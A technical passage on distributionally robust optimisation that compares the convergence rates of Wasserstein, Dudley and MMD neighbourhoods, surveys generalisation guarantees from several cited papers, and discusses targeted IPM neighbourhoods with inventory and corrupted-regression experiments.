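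A simple calculation shows that the slow Wasserstein and Dudley rates are real and not a weakness of the proofs. Let $P^*$ be uniform on a cube with side 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within $r$ of one record fill at most a cube of side $2r$, so the points within $r$ of any record have total probability at most $n(2r)^d$. All the mass of $P^*$ has to travel at least as far as the nearest record. Averaging that distance gives, for every possible sample,

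$$W_1(P,P^*)\ge\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

The Dudley distance is at least two thirds of this, because no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart. For $n=10{,}000$:

| Dimension | Wasserstein and Dudley rate | Least Wasserstein-1 distance | Least Dudley distance | MMD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

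The rate columns ignore constants, but the two columns of least distances are exact lower bounds for this example. In 100 dimensions, a single record at the centre of the cube is at Wasserstein-1 distance 0.495 from the uniform distribution, and 10,000 records can reduce this distance by at most 9%.

The dimension matters here even though both the data and the Dudley test functions are bounded. A bounded function can still dip at each of the 10,000 records and rise in the gaps between them, and in 100 dimensions those gaps contain nearly all the volume.

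The same effect can mislead anyone who estimates a shift by comparing old and new data. Two independent samples of 10,000 records from the uniform distribution on the 100-dimensional cube are on average at least 0.45 apart in Wasserstein-1 and at least 0.30 apart in the Dudley metric, although the distribution has not shifted.

If the data density is smooth, the neighbourhood can be smaller when it is centred on a smooth density estimate instead of the empirical distribution. Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*, show that estimators which exploit smoothness can converge faster than the empirical distribution. For densities of smoothness $\sigma$ that stay between two positive constants, the Wasserstein-1 rate is about $n^{-(1+\sigma)/(2\sigma+d)}$. With $\sigma=2$, $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.14, compared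 with 0.40 for the empirical distribution. The DRO methods with these guarantees usually centre the ball on the empirical distribution, so they don't benefit.

The MMD avoids the slow rate by testing fewer functions, but the norm of the loss can grow with dimension. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the bump-shaped loss of width 0.8 from the section on kernels has a slope of at most 0.76 in any number of dimensions, but its kernel norm is 1.10 in one dimension, 2.6 in ten and about 13,500 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a radius of 0.01 therefore gives a penalty of about 135 for a loss that never exceeds 1. Kernel DRO can instead use a wider bump that lies above the loss and has norm 1, but its average may be much higher than that of the loss.

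### Covering the loss instead of the distribution

A neighbourhood that contains $P^*$ guarantees an upper bound on the true risk, but a smaller one can be enough. The bound only requires each candidate model's worst-case risk to be at least its true risk, and average losses converge much faster than whole distributions.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average of one fixed loss between 0 and 1 exceeds the sample average by at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 records and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.012, whatever the dimension of the data. It rises to 0.029 if it must hold for a million candidate losses at once.

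A small Wasserstein ball can add this much to the loss. Suppose the adversary may move the records by any displacements whose average value of half the squared length is at most $\rho^2$. For a smooth loss and a small $\rho$, the average loss then rises by about

$$\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}.$$

If the average squared slope is 1, a radius of about 0.02 gives the required 0.029. The radius only has to be of order $1/\sqrt n$, as long as no candidate's loss is almost flat where the data lie.

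### Wasserstein guarantees without the slow rate

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, turn this idea into a theorem for the Wasserstein distance based on half the squared length. The radius $\rho$ may lie anywhere between a lower limit of order $1/\sqrt n$ and an upper limit that hardly depends on $n$. With probability $1-\delta$, the worst-case risk computed from the sample is then at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$ for every candidate loss $h$ and every $Q$ with

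$$W_2^2(P^*,Q)\le\rho\,(\rho-\rho_n),$$

where $\rho_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The true distribution is one such $Q$. A larger radius covers later shifts as well. For example, if $\rho_n=0.02$ and $\rho=0.1$, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.089, so sampling error uses up only about a tenth of the radius.

The upper limit comes from what they call the critical radius, the square root of

$$\inf_h\,\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dist}(z,\arg\max h)^2\big].$$

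An adversary with this radius can move all the data to the point where at least one candidate has its highest loss. That candidate's worst-case risk then equals its maximum loss and no longer depends on the data.

The theorem requires a convex, closed and bounded data space with $P^*$ strictly inside it. The losses must have two well-behaved derivatives, an average squared slope above some positive number for all candidates, and a regular shape near their maxima. A second theorem drops the condition on the maxima but gives a less explicit upper limit. ReLU networks fail the condition on derivatives.

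*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes most of these conditions. It allows ReLU networks, data that mix numbers and categories, and any continuous transport cost that is zero only when nothing moves. The data space and the class of losses must still be compact, the critical radius must be positive, and the class of losses must have a finite "Dudley entropy". This entropy measures how many clearly different losses the class contains, and is unrelated to the Dudley metric except that both are named after the same person.

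Their radius limits the average transport cost itself. When the cost is squared distance, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ therefore corresponds to a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this distance is 0.1 for 10,000 records, whereas the theorem of Azizian and colleagues requires only 0.01.

The result for plain distance also holds for the Dudley metric, because a Dudley neighbourhood contains the Wasserstein-1 neighbourhood of the same radius. The worst-case risk over the Dudley neighbourhood is therefore at least as high, so it also bounds the true risk. On bounded data, Dudley DRO needs a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ to cover sampling error in the loss, even though covering $P^*$ takes a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. The Dudley penalty $\varepsilon(\mathrm{osc}(h)/2+\mathrm{Lip}(h))$ has the same guarantee because it is an upper bound on the exact penalty.

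Le and Malick's theorem requires $\rho>\alpha/\sqrt n$ and $n>16(\alpha+\beta)^2/\rho_{\text{crit}}^2$, with explicit formulas for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that involve the largest absolute loss, the entropy of the class and a constant that reflects the geometry of the ball. Setting all three to 1 for illustration gives $\alpha\approx293$ and $\beta\approx108$ at 95% confidence. If the critical radius is also 1, the theorem applies only from about 2.6 million records, where the smallest permitted radius is 0.18. The theorem establishes how the radius should scale with $n$, but someone with 10,000 records would still have to set it by validation.

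### A fixed radius for attacks

In adversarial training the attack determines the radius, so we would rather know whether robustness on the sample carries over to the population at that same radius. Birrell and Shen prove that it does for a wide range of transport costs. Let $V(P)$ be the smallest worst-case risk that any model achieves at a fixed radius around $P$. If losses lie between 0 and $\beta$, then in either direction

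$$\Pr\big(\pm(V(P^*)-V(P))\ge 2D_n+t\big)\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\beta^2}\Big).$$

The term $D_n$ measures how rich the model class is and tends to zero under suitable conditions. For $\beta=1$ and 10,000 records, $t=0.012$ gives 95% confidence in each direction. Sampling error is a separate term added to the risk, so the radius doesn't have to cover it.

Their costs include soft versions of a pointwise attack. Moving an input a distance $t$ has zero cost if $t\le\delta$ and cost $\psi(t-\delta)$ otherwise, and changing its label is impossible. The adversary can leave the $\delta$-ball when a much more damaging input lies just outside. If the loss has slope at most $L$ in the input, $\psi(t)=t^2$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of cost, then the adversary's net gain on each record is within $L^2/(4\lambda)$ of the gain from the hard attack, which is confined to the ball. With $L=1$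 and $\lambda=10$, the difference is at most 0.025.

Birrell and Shen also cover neighbourhoods that combine transport with reweighting. The size of a change from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\inf_{\eta}\big\{D_f(\eta\,\Vert\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\},$$

where the adversary first reweights the records to get $\eta$, at the price of a φ-divergence $D_f$, and then moves them, at the transport cost $C$. During training, reweighting puts more emphasis on the attacked examples with the highest losses. The guarantee resembles the one above but applies only to classification, and its failure probability includes an extra term $e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$ for each class $y$ with probability $p_y$, where $p_0$ is a constant. This term has the form of Hoeffding's bound on the chance that a class is much rarer in the sample than in the population. For a class that makes up 1% of the data it is 0.14 at $n=10{,}000$ even with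 $p_0=0$, so the theorem cannot give 95% confidence there.

### A neighbourhood built from the losses

As mentioned earlier, the targeted IPM of Fang and colleagues limits only increases in the candidates' own losses. If $\Theta$ is the set of permitted decisions or model parameters, the neighbourhood contains every $Q$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h_{\theta'}]-\mathbb{E}_P[h_{\theta'}]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }\theta'\in\Theta,\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\lVert z\rVert^2\le\Omega.$$

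The second condition controls the tails. Fang and colleagues write the first condition as a single equation. They draw $\theta'$ from a distribution that covers all of $\Theta$ and require the average excess over $\varepsilon$ to be zero, counting shortfalls as zero. Losses change continuously with $\theta'$, so a violation at one decision would also occur at all nearby ones and make the average positive.

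The theory assumes that $\Theta$ is convex, closed and bounded, and that the loss is piecewise affine, meaning the maximum of finitely many functions, each affine in the data for a fixed decision and in the decision for fixed data. Inventory costs and absolute regression error have this form, but the loss of a neural network generally does not. The limit $\Omega$ must be greater than the sample's second moment and at least as large as the true second moment.

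To find the radius, Fang and colleagues cover $\Theta$ with a fine grid, bound the sampling error at each grid point, and use continuity for the decisions in between. If $\Theta$ has dimension $m$ and lies within $R$ of the origin, and average losses change at a rate of at most $L$ with the decision, the grid needs at most $(1+2RL\sqrt n)^m$ points. For losses between 0 and 1, combining this with Hoeffding's inequality gives

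$$\varepsilon=\frac1{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\frac{m\log(1+2RL\sqrt n)+\log(1/\delta)}2}+2\right).$$

With $R=L=1$, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.046 for two decision variables, 0.073 for ten and 0.18 for a hundred. Fang and colleagues call the rate dimension-free because the power of $n$ does not depend on the dimension of the data. The radius still grows with the number of decision variables, and a linear model has one for every feature.

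With high probability, the chosen decision's true loss exceeds the lowest possible true loss by at most $\varepsilon$ plus the sampling error for a single decision. The proof uses the constraint at the best decision, which stops the adversary from raising its average loss by more than $\varepsilon$.

The same recipe works whenever one can bound the error of an estimated average loss:

- For records from a Markov chain, the sampling error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ measures how slowly the chain forgets its past. At $\lambda=0.9$ the factor is 4.4, so 19 dependent records are worth about one independent record.
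- For contaminated records, the median of means replaces the sample average. One splits the records into blocks, averages the loss in each block and takes the median of these averages. The error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if fewer than half the records are outliers.
- For decisions that depend on context, such as today's weather, the rate falls to $n^{-1/(c+2)}$ with $c$ context variables. With ten of them and 10,000 records this is 0.46, so here the dimension does return.

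They also cover losses with tails somewhat heavier than exponential, and data in which outcomes are missing for people whom an earlier decision rejected.

### Sampling the decisions

A computer cannot check a constraint for every $\theta'$ in $\Theta$, so Fang and colleagues draw $M$ decisions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ at random and impose the constraint only there. The adversary has fewer restrictions, which makes the result more cautious and leaves the upper bound on the true risk valid. For each $\theta$, the worst case is the smallest value of

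$$a+b\,\Omega+\sum_{m=1}^M w_m\big(\mathbb{E}_P[h_{\theta_m}]+\varepsilon\big)$$

over numbers $a$ and non-negative $b,w_1,\dots,w_M$ for which $a+b\lVert z\rVert^2+\sum_m w_mh_{\theta_m}(z)$ is at least $h_\theta(z)$ at every possible $z$. As in Kernel DRO, a simpler function lies above the loss, but here it consists largely of other candidates' losses. For piecewise affine losses and suitable data spaces, this becomes a second-order cone programme, which standard software solves.

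The sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt M$, up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that is large if the random draws rarely fall near the decisions that matter. One test isolated this error by using $\varepsilon=0$ and a problem with a known solution. The gap to the best decision was about 1% at $M=500$ in 5, 25 and 100 dimensions.

### Inventory and corrupted regression

The inventory experiment had three products with mean demands of 5, 6 and 6. An unsold unit cost 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the product, and a missing unit cost 1. The aim was to minimise the average cost in the worst 5% of cases. Fang and colleagues used 10 to 150 records, 800 sampled decisions and 50 trials for each sample size, and measured costs on 10,000 new demands. They compared their method with ordinary training and with DRO based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances.

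The targeted method had the lowest mean cost under all four types of demand. Its lead was clearest for heavy-tailed demand, and it narrowed with more data when demand followed a truncated normal distribution. In a second run with one, three and five products, the three methods had similar mean costs for one product, and the targeted method's lead grew with the number of products. Fang and colleagues plot these costs but do not tabulate them.

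The theory explains the results only in part. One demand type followed a Pareto distribution, whose tails are too heavy for the theorems to apply. The test functions were also ordinary costs, while the objective was the average of the worst 5% of costs. If an adversary concentrates a rise of $\varepsilon$ in the average cost on those worst cases, their average can rise by up to $20\varepsilon$, so the bound on excess loss does not apply.

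In the regression experiment, clean responses were an exact linear function of the features. An adversary corrupted 20% of the training records by multiplying the features by 10 and the response by −100, then adding 0.1 to the response. The experiment used 10 to 100 training records, 1 to 50 features, 50 trials and a clean test set of 1,000 records.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wasserstein DRO | Barely improved with more records |
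| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Worked reasonably well with few features, but lost its advantage as their number grew |
| Targeted IPM with median of means | Stable as the number of features grew, and clearly best with 50 |

With 50 records and 10 features, the outlier-robust method of Nietert and colleagues had its highest errors at moderate corruption, where outliers do harm but are too close for the method to trim them. The targeted method's error barely changed as the feature multiplier rose from 5 to 20.

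These results use radii tuned by validation rather than the radii in the theorems. In the inventory problem, validation chose the radius from values between 0.001 and 900. In the regression problem, it chose the number of blocks and a multiple, between 0.01 and 10, of a theoretical radius. That radius used a contamination factor of 1.67, whereas the theorem's factor for 20% outliers is 3.6. The experiments therefore support the shape of the neighbourhood more than the formula for its size.

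### What a loss-based radius gives up

Suppose the losses are $|\theta-z|$ for estimates $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and all the data are at 0. The constraint at $\theta'=0$ limits the average of $|z|$ to $\varepsilon$, and the other constraints then follow from the triangle inequality. If the second-moment limit is loose, the neighbourhood is exactly a Wasserstein-1 ball. The adversary can raise the loss of every estimate by $\varepsilon$, so robust training picks the same estimate as ordinary training.

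When some decisions are less exposed than others, the protection that a given $\varepsilon$ provides for one decision can depend on which others are allowed. Suppose a stake $\theta$ between 0 and 1 loses $\theta z$, where $z$ averages 0 in the data. The largest stake limits the average of $z$ to $\varepsilon$, so a stake of $\theta$ has a worst-case loss of $\varepsilon\theta$, and robust training favours small stakes. If stakes of up to 10 are allowed, the same $\varepsilon$ limits the average of $z$ to $\varepsilon/10$. The worst-case loss considered for a stake of 1 then falls from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/10$, although the data are the same. The sampling theory would partly correct this by prescribing a larger $\varepsilon$ for the more variable losses, but someone who picks $\varepsilon$ by hand would have to notice the problem.

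When the objective is the average loss, the exact targeted neighbourhood never adds more than $\varepsilon$ to it, so the robust decision's training loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. The neighbourhood gives reasonable protection against sampling error but little against a later shift. If a new hospital's patients raise every model's loss by 0.2, their distribution lies outside any targeted neighbourhood with a radius below 0.2. Raising the radius to 0.2 makes the guarantee circular, because it limits the rise in loss to 0.2 only for distributions that raise the loss by at most 0.2.

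With a Dudley or Wasserstein penalty, we can convert a known change in the data, such as a sensor's error, into a limit on the loss, but we have no similar way to do this with a targeted radius.
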